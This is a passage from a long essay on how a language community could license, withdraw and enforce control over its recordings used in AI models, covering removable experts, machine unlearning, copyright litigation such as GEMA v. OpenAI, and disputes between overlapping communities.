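Researchers at IBM and the University of São Paulo chose to release nothing publicly. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes their work with speakers of Guarani Mbya, which has about 6,000 speakers in Brazil. The Tenondé Porã community, on the outskirts of São Paulo, invited them in 2023. They held weekly two-hour workshops at its high school, where students tried out prototypes and discussed how to improve them. One result was a simple writing assistant with a dictionary, word prediction and basic translation.

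The team follows four procedures to contain possible damage:

- Everyone who handles language data learns about the ethical issues and the danger of releasing it without authorization.
- The team doesn't release the data or the models publicly, even to other AI researchers.
- It tests or deploys prototypes only with the community's express authorization, partly because they may produce offensive language.
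- It tells the community which data and models exist and what is wrong with them, and sets up protocols for their control and use.

These procedures protect against the usual way researchers lose control of a model, which is by publishing it. They also leave each new use for the community to decide. But unless the protocols give the community an enforceable right, it has to trust the researchers and whoever runs the laboratory after them. Other scientists also can't easily check the results. The containment covers only this team's models, and another developer could collect many of the same dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales that Pinhanez and colleagues used to build their translator.

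In the invented case, full containment would defeat the purpose of the license, because hospitals could not use the model. But it would suit the ceremonial filter, which may need training on the ceremonial tapes. The association could train the filter on its own computer and run it there as part of a hosted service, so the company would never receive the tapes or the filter's weights.

### FlexOlmo's removable experts

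A developer can also build a model so that one owner's data affects only one part of it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, do this with a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token, a word or piece of a word. Developers normally train all the experts together, which mixes everyone's data. FlexOlmo keeps them apart:

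1. The developer trains a public model on data that anyone may use. FlexOlmo's has 7 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from a trillion tokens.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert, identical to the public one at first. The owner trains only the new expert and its entry in the router, and freezes everything else. The data stays on the owner's computers.
3. The router entry is a list of numbers that summarizes the owner's kind of text. It starts as an average over sample documents, and training then adjusts it.
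4. The developer collects the finished experts and combines their router entries. Because each expert learned to work alongside the same frozen public model, they can work together without joint training.
5. When someone uses the model, the router scores every expert for each token and blends the outputs of those with the highest scores.
6. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router entry. No retraining is necessary.

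The model blends the experts using a formula called softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a math expert scores 2 for some token, a news expert 1 and the public expert 0. Their weights are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the owner of the math data withdraws, the math expert is removed, and the weights of the news and public experts rise to about 73% and 27%. The model can still answer, but it no longer uses what the math expert learned.

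Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit posts. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the average score in their main results rises from 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24%. Much of the gain came from math, where the score went from 8 to 49, and code, where it went from 1 to 17. Results on general multiple-choice questions barely changed.

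Keeping the data separate lowered performance modestly. In a smaller experiment with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data at once, using twice as much computing, scored 51.5. The full FlexOlmo also uses 20 billion parameters for each token instead of the public model's 7 billion, so it takes more computing to run.

Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. An owner who withdraws therefore takes away something users would notice, which gives the owner some bargaining power. Because the withdrawal doesn't break the whole product, the developer is also less likely to resist it.

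While an expert remains in the model, it can still leak text from its training data. The researchers gave the model the openings of 10,000 math documents and checked whether it could continue them almost word for word. The full model did so for only 0.7% of the documents, or about 70, and the math expert alone for 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on them. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

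### What removing an expert leaves behind

FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on keeping the shared layers frozen, which doesn't work for every kind of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), a team that includes several of FlexOlmo's creators applied its approach to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. An expert for using software tools scored 20 with the shared layers frozen, hardly better than before training, and 46 with some of them unfrozen. The team therefore let some shared layers change and averaged the different versions at the end. Deleting an expert from such a model would probably leave some of its owner's influence in the averaged layers.

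A developer can't count on finding removable parts in a finished model. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) looked for groups of experts that handled only one language or skill. Of six candidates in a large model, only the group for Arabic passed the strict test. *EMO* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its experts specialize by subject, which would let a developer switch subjects on and off. Those switches would control what the model can do, but the training method doesn't keep each owner's data in a separate expert.

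The association would also have much less data. FlexOlmo's owners each trained on 50 billion tokens, while a transcript of all 400 hours would contain perhaps 4 million words. A more realistic choice is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. The association could ask for one adapter for everyday speech and another for the forty singers' voices. If the company broke the rule on cloning, it would have to delete the singers' adapter, but the hospitals could keep their transcripts.

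Removing a part of the model withdraws that part's contribution but does not control how the rest behaves. Without the singers' adapter, the company's assistant might still imitate a well-known singer from recordings on the internet. If it helped a supervisor search forty phone calls for talk of a union before the removal, it would still do so afterward. Removal could also weaken the ceremonial filter if the filter relied on the deleted part. The association therefore still needs its output and use rules, and it should repeat the tests after any removal.

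### Fresh consent for each version

Suppose five of the speakers want to withdraw in the third year of the license. The company can quickly delete their tapes, but the current model has already learned from them. The surest way to respect a change of mind is to ask again before training each new version, which fits a license like Stim's that requires new permission for retraining.

For this to work, the association needs a register that lists every recording, the people on it and the versions they have agreed to. The company would announce each training run 60 days ahead, the association would contact the speakers, and the company would train only on the recordings in the final list. About 93 of the 140 speakers are still alive, so the association would have to phone about 93 people and talk to some heirs. A project with half a million contributors couldn't phone everyone and would have to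 rely on messages that many people never open.

The association has to decide in advance how to treat speakers who don't reply. For synthetic voices, it should treat silence as refusal, because a singer has a lot to lose. For everyday talk, some people won't reply because they have moved or fallen ill, and leaving them all out would slowly empty the archive. Speakers could choose at the start whether their permission continues until they cancel it, if privacy law allows.

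Someone who withdraws the day after the list closes has to wait for the next version, perhaps a year later. Customers who downloaded the old version may never replace it. This problem is much smaller with a hosted API, because the host can retire the old version for everyone at once.

### Retraining without the withdrawn recordings

The company could remove the five speakers from an existing model by training it again without them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls retraining from scratch infeasible in most cases for large language models. Developers can limit how much of the training a deletion affects by dividing the data into separate portions, or shards, but they have to do this before training starts.

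A specialist speech model is much cheaper to retrain. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model in an hour on 32 graphics processors. Repeating that would cost about $100, assuming $3 per processor per hour. A larger model would cost more, and testing would add to the bill, but a company could afford to retrain every year.

This is only possible if the company adds the association's recordings at the last stage of training. If it mixes them into the large model that serves hundreds of other languages, removing five people's recordings means repeating the most expensive part of the work. The license should therefore require the company to use the recordings only for fine-tuning and to keep a copy of the model from just before that stage. Such a clause costs the company little at the start and would do more to make withdrawal possible than a general promise to delete data on request.

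### How completely unlearning removes a speaker

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to try to remove the influence of particular data, without repeating the training. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a problem very close to the association's. The researchers trained a speech recognizer on English sentences read aloud, then tried to make it forget five of the 108 speakers in the collection.

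Their method first finds where each speaker's internal representations cluster in the model. It then adjusts the model to push the five speakers' representations away from those clusters, while training continues on everyone else's speech. To check the result, the researchers built an attack that uses the model's internal signals to guess whether a person was in the training data. A score near 50% means the attack does about as well as a coin toss.

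The attack scored 60.1% on the five speakers before unlearning and 52.6% afterward. It scored 52.7% on a model that had never learned from them, so by this measure unlearning worked about as well as retraining. The model could still transcribe the five speakers, getting about 10 words in 100 wrong, up from 9 before unlearning.

Other methods in the same test did badly. One of them raised the model's error rate on the five speakers to almost 100%, yet the attack identified them more easily than before. A company that demonstrated this model to the association might appear to have erased the speakers, because the model could no longer transcribe them. If one of the speakers later became a patient at one of the hospitals, the model would fail to transcribe their speech and would also leave them easier to identify.

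Even the best result left the remaining speakers more vulnerable to the attack, whose score on them rose from 70.4% to 74.8%. Retraining without the five lowered it slightly, to 69.8%. The experiment was also small, and it used clear recordings of one person reading at a time, while the association's tapes are full of people talking over each other in kitchens. The attack was simple, and a determined expert could improve on it.

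*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a language model to forget may change how it retrieves knowledge without removing it, so that a reworded question brings it back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examines whether further training, new prompts or compression can reverse unlearning. A test that uses only the original questions would not detect knowledge recovered in any of these ways.

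Withdrawn data can also survive in copies outside the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted invented secrets in an AI assistant's stored conversations. After deleting the original records, they could still extract up to about a fifth of the secrets from summaries the assistant had made. Rewriting the summaries halved the leak, and a full purge ended it. If the company's assistant can search the archive, a withdrawal has to cover transcripts, summaries, search indexes and backups as well as audio.

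Xu and colleagues distinguish deleting a record, suppressing an answer and removing the data's influence, and argue that each needs its own evidence. They also want developers to repeat the tests after later updates, because new training can bring information back. The license could require the company to report which of the three it has done for each withdrawal, and to compare any unlearned model with one retrained without those speakers' data. For a small speech model, though, a company that has paid to retrain the model might as well release that version.

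Unlearning also tends to need data that a careful license requires the company to destroy. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ren, Rammohan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most methods need the rest of the training data to keep the model working while it forgets. The paper's own method uses only the recordings to be forgotten, and it preserved much but not all of the model's accuracy. The association can avoid the problem by keeping the master copy of the archive and lending the company the permitted recordings whenever it needs to retrain.

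Before the woman who described her brother's illness agrees to anything, the association should tell her what withdrawing would achieve. She can keep her tapes out of later versions of the model, and the company can replace the version it hosts. But nobody can recall a copy that a customer has downloaded, and the model will still be able to transcribe her voice.

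## Proving a breach and obtaining a remedy

In the fourth year of the license, a cleaner at the fish-processing plant photographs a printout of what workers said on their breaks. The printout has the name of the hospitals' dictation software at the bottom. The same month, one of the twelve composers recognizes her own verse in a song from a music app, whose developer has never dealt with the association.

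Before either complaint can succeed, someone has to establish whether the developer used the community's material, whether anyone broke a rule, who may sue and on what legal ground, and what a court could order.

### Contract claims and copyright claims

The association can bring a contract claim against the company over the fish plant. It has to prove only that the company broke a promise, whether or not copyright protects the tapes. The company would have broken one if it left the surveillance ban out of a customer's contract or missed the deadline for suspending an account. But the association can't bring this claim against the plant, which bought its software from a reseller and made no promise to the association.

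The developer of the music app signed nothing either, so the composer needs copyright, which applies even to people who have signed no agreement. She has to show that the developer copied something that copyright protects and that no exception allowed it. Copyright protects her melody and her words, but not a style of singing, the facts in a story or the language itself. If the app had learned the language from the tapes and generated a new song about herring, she would have no claim over the new song. Copyright also does not help against the plant, which recorded its own workers and copied nobody's song.

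The limit on facts matters in *Like Company v. Google*, a case about chatbot answers now before the EU's highest court. The publisher's website had reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Google's chatbot for a summary, it described a special pool, with measurements, that the article never mentioned. The court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, thought this answer probably did not infringe the publisher's rights. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), those rights protect an article's form of expression and do not give anyone a monopoly on the news.

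### License conditions and promises

A licensor can sometimes bring a copyright claim even against someone who accepted its license, depending on whether the broken term was a condition of the permission or just a promise.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court considered a dispute over free software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen's license let anyone copy and change the files "provided that" they kept the credits and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product and did neither. A lower court thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, and refused to order Katzer to stop. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that someone who ignores the conditions on their permission to copy is copying without permission. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 in a 2010 settlement.

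In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another US appeals court held that breaching a license infringes copyright only when the breach involves something that copyright controls, such as copying. Blizzard's license for the online game World of Warcraft banned bots, which are programs that play automatically. The court found that players who used bots broke their contract but didn't infringe copyright.

Using the model to spy on workers resembles running a bot, so adding "provided that nobody uses the model for surveillance" to the license would probably not turn spying into infringement, at least in a US court. The association could instead attach the condition to later copying. The license might let the company copy the tapes for each new version only if it has suspended every customer it knows to be spying on people. A company that ignored a report of spying and retrained anyway would then be copying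 without permission.

### Who may sue

The association signed the license, so it can sue for a breach. The speakers did not sign, so the license should state that they can enforce the rules that protect them. A copyright claim normally belongs to the owner of the work or to someone with an exclusive license. For the tune in the music app, that means the composer or perhaps her collecting society, but not the association.

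In *Bulun Bulun v. R & T Textiles* (1998), an Australian court considered whether an artist's people could also sue over his work. A company had imported fabric that copied John Bulun Bulun's painting of a place sacred to his people, the Ganalbingu. He sued as the copyright owner, and the company conceded his claim. The Ganalbingu also claimed a share in the copyright. The judge rejected their claim but held that Bulun Bulun owed them a duty of loyalty, which included acting against anyone who copied the painting. If he had refused to act, they might have been able to go to court themselves.

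A council could write a similar duty into its agreements with composers, along with a promise to pay for the lawyer. Otherwise a composer who doesn't want to sue could leave the community without a claim.

The workers at the fish plant have rights of their own. In the EU, they could complain to a data protection regulator if their employer secretly recorded them, regardless of the license's terms.

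### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the German music society, has won two judgments against AI developers in the same Munich court. In the first case, it sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and a children's song about Christmas baking. GEMA had simply asked ChatGPT for the words. In one example prompt, the user tells the chatbot that it is an expert on lyrics and then asks for the text of a song (Förster, 2026). Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the chatbot returned the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes.

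OpenAI argued that its models hold patterns learned from all their training data, not particular songs. On November 11, 2025, the court held that the models did contain copies. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, the court left open how memorization works. The court compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that texts so long and complex could not match by chance, so GEMA didn't need to see OpenAI's training data.

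OpenAI also relied on the text-and-data-mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers gathering text and converting it into a form that software can analyze, but held that storing a whole song in a model goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's answers because the prompts were simple. If a user had contrived prompts to extract the lyrics, the user might have been responsible instead.

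The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in its answers, and each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI also had to pay damages and tell GEMA how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. That claim was the part of the case closest to a behavior rule, since it concerned how the chatbot represented people rather than what it copied.

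### GEMA v. Suno

In the second case, GEMA sued Suno, a US company whose software generates songs from a short description, over six songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* names five of them: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". The sixth was "Mambo No. 5", according to ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six. It had taken the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical lock.

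GEMA entered each song's lyrics, title and a musical style, but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It repeated the same prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song, and Suno's software produced recognizable parts of the original music. Suno argued that the prompts had steered its software toward the originals. The court rejected this because repeating an open-ended prompt adds no musical instructions. Morrison Foerster expects this issue to be important on appeal.

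Suno's objection is partly right, because lyrics largely determine how many notes a line needs and where the stresses fall. But they don't determine the tune, and a long melodic match is unlikely to be an accident even after 176 attempts. Picking the closest results would exaggerate how often Suno copies, but the court only had to decide whether the model contained the songs.

In its judgment of July 31, 2026, the court found four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorizing them in the model, offering the model to the public, and reproducing the songs in its output (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of a recording but can still reproduce the song.

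A German court would not normally rule on copying in the United States. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that this one relied on a section of Germany's collecting societies law that music publishers and record labels cannot use. An association of speakers couldn't use it either, unless it was itself a collecting society. The court applied US law and found that the training was not fair use, mainly because simple prompts had produced music substantially similar to the originals.

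Suno also argued that it would meet its copyright obligations by publishing the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires. The court disagreed because the summary exists to help rights holders enforce their rights. It ordered Suno to stop using the songs without permission, provide information and pay damages, and left the amount to be decided later.

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the first judgment as pending before Munich's appeal court, and CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* describes the second as not yet final.

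Even if GEMA wins every appeal, it will have no general say in how the models behave. The orders cover nine lyrics and six pieces of music, and protecting another lyric would require a new claim or an agreement. ChatGPT can still write an insulting poem about one of the songwriters, and Suno can still produce disco in the style of "Daddy Cool". The judgments give developers a stronger reason to buy licenses, such as the one for PLAI, the music dataset that GEMA launched eight days before it won against Suno. A collecting society could put behavior rules in such a license, but it would have to negotiate them.

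### Courts that ruled for developers

A week before the first Munich judgment, a London court ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. The judge accepted expert evidence that the model's 3.44 gigabytes of weights could not store all its training images, which took up about 220,000 gigabytes. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain.

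This comparison shows that the model can't contain a copy of every picture, but it could still contain copies of a few that appeared many times in its training data. The judge accepted that such memorization can happen, but Getty hadn't claimed that its own works were memorized. Taylor Wessing therefore thinks the two courts reached different results mainly because the evidence differed, while The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the rulings. Taylor Wessing's explanation seems better, because GEMA showed the songs' lyrics in the model's output and Getty had no comparable evidence.

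Proof was also decisive in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which a group of authors lost in California in June 2025. Their expert couldn't get Meta's models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books, and they had no good evidence of lost sales. Two days earlier, another California judge had held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The authors were paid because of how Anthropic had obtained the books, and they gained no influence over what its models may output.

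German courts have also sided with a developer. LAION, a nonprofit that builds datasets for training image models, had downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke, and in December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court ruled against him. Reed Smith reports that the court applied the text-and-data-mining exceptions to building a dataset and doubted that every opt-out is machine-readable. The website that hosted Kneschke's picture had written its opt-out in ordinary sentences. The ruling is compatible with the Munich judgments, which also allow developers to copy works to prepare a dataset.

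Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* is harder to reconcile with them. Although he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, he added that the exception generally permits it. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he reads the requirement of lawful access as barring the use of obviously illegal sources and the bypassing of technical protection. The paper also reports that he accepts robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may collect, as a way to opt out, and thinks ordinary terms of use might suffice if current software can reliably interpret them.

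Suno would probably fail the lawful access requirement because it bypassed YouTube's technical protection. GEMA's victory over OpenAI is more vulnerable, since it depends heavily on the exception not covering memorized lyrics. But GEMA had reserved its members' rights, which may give it a second argument.

The judges are now deliberating. *Comment of the European Copyright Society* warns them that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy without settling whether creators consent or how they share the income.

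### Finding out what a developer used

GEMA could get its evidence by prompting ChatGPT. A speech recognizer only transcribes the audio it is given, so the association can't prompt one to reproduce a recording. The association will need other evidence that an outside party trained a model on its recordings.

The training summary required by the AI Act may give a first clue to a breach. Szpunar points to it as a way for owners to check whether developers respected their opt-outs. But under the official template, developers list the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material, not individual works. A small archive could therefore supply every recording of a language and still not appear. The duty to publish a summary also applies only to general-purpose models, and a specialist speech recognizer may well not be one.

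A court can demand much more. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. The association can get some of the same access without a lawsuit if its license requires the company to keep a list of the files in each training run and let an auditor inspect that list. The list wouldn't prove that the company used no other files, but an employee who falsified it would be taking a personal risk.

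Outsiders can also try to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a recording. The attack that researchers used to check unlearning did only somewhat better than guessing, so its result would be a useful warning sign but poor evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that most such attacks cannot provide proof, because nobody can measure how often they wrongly implicate a developer. Measuring that would require the same model trained without the disputed data, and no such model exists.

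One recommendation is to plant random markers before releasing the data. The association could invent 40 place names with unusual spellings, arrange them in 20 similar pairs and toss a coin to choose one name from each pair. A speaker records both names, but the association adds only the chosen one to the tapes it hands over. Years later, it plays both recordings to a suspect model. If the model had never encountered the tapes, the chance of it doing better on the released name in at least 16 of the 20 pairs would be about 0.6%.

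The markers only work if they leave a trace in the model, and they may not. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues hid invented sentences in books and trained a small language model on them. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions, and had moderate success with long ones repeated 1,000 times. A speech model might learn an odd place name faster, but the association should test this on its own model first. It would also have to warn honest licensees about the invented villages, which might otherwise appear in hospital notes.

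Output tests like GEMA's work best on famous works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that one of Meta's models had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. For a novel by Richard Kadrey, for whom the case against Meta is named, the figure was about 0.1%. Popular texts appear many times in training data, but the association's songs don't, so a large model trained on them once would probably not reproduce them. A developer that fine-tuned a model on the tapes several times would be easier to catch.

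Audio fingerprinting, which YouTube uses to find copied uploads, identifies a particular recording. It would detect reposted copies of the tapes, but would usually miss the same tune generated by an app in a new voice.

Attribution methods, like the one Stim's license uses to divide money, are less reliable as proof of copying. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace (2025) finds passages in a model's training data that match its answer word for word, but its makers caution that a match doesn't mean the passage caused the answer. Testing for a cause means retraining the model without the work and seeing what changes. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the results of such retraining almost perfectly, far better than earlier methods had. But their experiments used fairly small models, and their method needs full access to the training process, which a court's expert might get but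 an individual composer won't.

### Damages, injunctions, loss of access and deletion

Damages usually compensate for a loss or equal what a license would have cost. At the $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement, twelve songs would bring in $36,000, which might not cover the legal fees. On the same terms, unregistered songs would receive nothing, because the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. US law also limits statutory damages, which need no proof of loss, to works registered in time. Composers who expect American developers to use their songs therefore have good reason to register them.

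Putting a price on surveillance is even harder, so the license should set a sum in advance, such as €2,000 for each day the company is late in suspending a customer. English courts enforce such sums unless they are out of all proportion to the interest they protect, and many other legal systems have a similar limit.

An injunction orders someone to stop, and fines for disobeying it can exceed any damages. A filter might satisfy an order that covers only outputs. The Munich order against OpenAI also covers the copies inside the model, which a filter leaves in place, so OpenAI would presumably have to retrain the model or withdraw it from Germany. Suno could move its model off German servers, but it would still infringe whenever it delivered one of the songs to a German user.

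Cutting off access is faster because it needs no judge, but it works only against a developer that needs something from the other side. Szpunar thinks publishers have strong bargaining power because chatbots need news. Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Google uses the same software to collect pages for its search engine and chatbot. A publisher that blocks this software may disappear from search results, while Google can turn to another newspaper. The association would be in a stronger position if it hosted the model or if the company relied on it to correct transcripts.

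An order to delete a model is the most drastic remedy. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and required it to delete the algorithms it had built with their pictures. The regulator held this power, and the users could only complain. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but kept its models.

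Even if the license made deletion a penalty, a court would probably hesitate to order the whole speech model deleted over one fish plant's breach, because that would punish nurses and patients. Deleting only the singers' adapter after an unauthorized clone would be easier to defend.

### What the association could prove and win

| Complaint | Best evidence | Who can act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
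| The model transcribes ceremonial speech | A failed test under the license | The association | The company repairs the filter |
| The fish plant monitors its workers | The photograph and the software's account records | The association against the company, and the workers against the plant | The plant loses its account, and the company pays if it acted late |
| The music app sings a composer's verse | Repeated simple prompts, with every result saved | The composer or her collecting society | An order covering that song, and perhaps a license fee |
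| A stranger trains a speech model on the everyday tapes | The invented place names | The association, as owner of the recordings | Uncertain, because an exception may apply |

The ceremonial filter is the easiest case. The parties have already agreed on a test and a threshold, so the association needs only the test results to prove a breach, and the company will probably repair the filter without a lawsuit.

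In the fish plant case, the photograph counts as credible evidence and starts the five-day deadline. The company can ask the dictation firm to identify the account and close it. If the plant's contract doesn't include the ban on surveillance, the association should find out who left it out. The omission is a separate breach if the company was responsible, but if the dictation firm was, the association can sue it only if the firm's contract gives the association that right. The workers might get more from the regulator, which can order the plant to stop recording them with any software.

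A speech model built by a stranger is the hardest case. Even if the place names prove that the developer used the tapes, an EU court may find that the text-and-data-mining exception allowed the use. The association can improve its chances in advance by keeping the recordings behind a login and reserving its rights in robots.txt. A developer that broke through the login would have trouble claiming lawful access under either the Munich court's reasoning or Szpunar's.

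The composer should ask the app for her song by title and opening line, without hinting at the tune, and save every attempt, including the failures. If she belongs to the national society, it could approach GEMA about a claim in Germany. The three composers who never joined a society would have to find a court and a lawyer on their own. If she wins, the app has to stop singing her verse, but it can still sing new songs in her language.

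## Settling conflicts between groups

About 9,000 more people speak the same language across the river from the association's town, in another country. They call it by a different name, so nobody counted them among the 6,000. Fourteen of the 140 people on the association's tapes came from there, and their recordings make up 35 of the 400 hours. When the neighbors' council hears about the license, it asks for control of those 35 hours. It also wants the company to publish the finished model's weights, so that anyone on either side of the river can use them to build an app.

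The association now faces three kinds of conflict:

- Two bodies claim the same material. The association owns the 35 hours of tape, but the neighbors' council represents the people who speak on them.
- Two bodies set incompatible rules for one model. The association wants the model to refuse a funeral chant. Across the river, people sing the same chant at a public festival, and their council wants the model to subtitle it.
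- A group's rule clashes with general law or with a user's legitimate need. A deaf woman in the association's town follows funerals through live captions on her phone, and the captions stop when the chant begins.

Unlike the association's members, the two communities share no procedure for settling disagreements. Deciding who controls the tapes also wouldn't settle the dispute over the chant, because each community has a good claim to make rules about its own ceremonies.

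### Tribe, subtribe and family

Māori institutions have long dealt with overlapping authority. A tribe contains subtribes, which contain extended families, and any of them may have a claim to the same story. Taiuru argues that no single body can represent all Māori, because tribes are independent and most don't elect their representatives. Taiuru therefore wrote separate data licenses for tribes, subtribes, families, organizations and *marae*, or communal meeting places. The licenses for tribes, subtribes and marae are almost identical except for the guardian they name. They help a developer who already knows whom to ask, but don't settle who prevails when a family and its subtribe both claim a grandmother's story.

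One subtribe, Ngāti Tiipa, divides authority by the kind of data. *The Māori Data Privacy Framework* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025) describes the subtribe's digital archive, which covers ancestors born between 1750 and 1900. The subtribe is the guardian of data about ancestors, genealogy and land, while living people keep authority over their own contact details and health records. The genealogies have sometimes revealed painful facts, often about relationships between close relatives, so the subtribe is working out how to show certain records only to direct descendants and how to let families decide about access. In May 2024, a meeting decided to reconvene a council that first met in 1862, to serve as an umbrella authority over the subtribe's collective rights.

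The two communities could divide decisions about the 35 hours of tape in the same way. A family would decide about the story of a brother's illness, and the neighbors' council would decide about ceremonies from its side of the river. The association would store the tapes but not decide how anyone used them. This wouldn't settle which council decides for a speaker whose parents come from opposite sides of the river. Tirou, Smith and colleagues raise the same problem for people with both Māori and Pacific heritage, asking who speaks for their data and whose protocols take precedence. The association could let such a speaker choose a council for her own recordings, though her cousins might object to her choice for the family's stories.

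The Biocultural label that Kukutai mentions for data with several rights-holding communities gives a developer some warning of a shared claim. The label's template text in Local Contexts' *BC Multiple Communities* makes use depend on "discussion and negotiation" with all of them. Local Contexts' *TK Multiple Communities*, the version for traditional knowledge, adds that they must decide collectively. Neither label provides a way to break a tie. A conscientious developer would have to wait until everyone agreed, so in practice the labels favor any community that wants to refuse or is slow to respond.

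### Courts and equal shares

In New Zealand, the Māori Land Court can resolve disputes over who represents a group of Māori. Section 30 of *Te Ture Whenua Maori Act 1993* (New Zealand Legislation, 1993) allows it to determine the most appropriate representatives for a negotiation, a consultation or a division of property. The law encourages the parties to settle their differences before the court has to decide.

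Settling a conflict between groups can take a long time. In the Māori Appellate Court's *Aperahama and Ors v Anderson and Ors* (2022), two committees each claimed to be the governing body of the Rātana Church. The lower court had declined to choose between them because the church has some non-Māori members. According to Rainey Collins' *Māori Appellate Court directs lower Court to reconsider decision*, the appeal judges held that a Māori group may include such members, and sent the case back. After two courts, the committees still had no ruling on which of them governed the church. A ruling would still help a company that needs to know who can sign for a group. But most countries have no such court, and the association's dispute crosses a border.

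South Africa settled rival claims to income from rooibos tea by dividing the money. Companies had developed the tea with the help of San and Khoi knowledge. The South African San Council claimed a share of the income in 2010, and the National Khoisan Council later joined the claim. In 2019 the industry agreed to pay a levy of 1.5% of the price that farmers receive. The first payment, about 12.2 million rand, was split equally between the two councils' trusts, according to the South African Government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities*.

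Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives (2025), in *SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough*, report that small-scale farmers with deep ties to the plant were included in the agreement only through one of the councils. They receive 5% of the benefits, and some of them don't recognize the councils' authority. Sharing money between two organizations can therefore leave out people whom neither represents well. Sharing this way also works only for money. The association could give the neighbors 35/400 of the company's fee, or about 9%, but it can't divide a decision to publish the weights.

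### Disputed opt-outs in Europe

Rival claims also affect the right to keep songs out of AI training. The EU's text-and-data-mining exception leaves the opt-out to the rights holder, but a composer, a singer and a record company can all hold rights in one recorded song. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025) drew replies from 24 member states, many of which included answers from their collecting societies. Several respondents reported confusion over who has the mandate to opt out. In one country, some large societies had opted out for all their members, while smaller ones said they had no mandate on AI.

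Producers and performers disagree too, because some producers claim the right to license their whole catalogs, including the performers' rights, without asking the performers again. Music societies also struggle to opt out, because developers usually collect recordings from other websites. The societies don't control the rights in those recordings, so they can't attach an opt-out to the files.

Doubt about who may object helps the developer where the law allows copying unless someone validly objects. It would help the rights holders if the law required permission first, since a careful developer would wait for every signature. To reduce this doubt, each of the twelve composers in the invented case could authorize the society in writing to opt out for her, and ask the owner of the recording to attach the same reservation wherever the file appears online.

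### What the 52% figure measures

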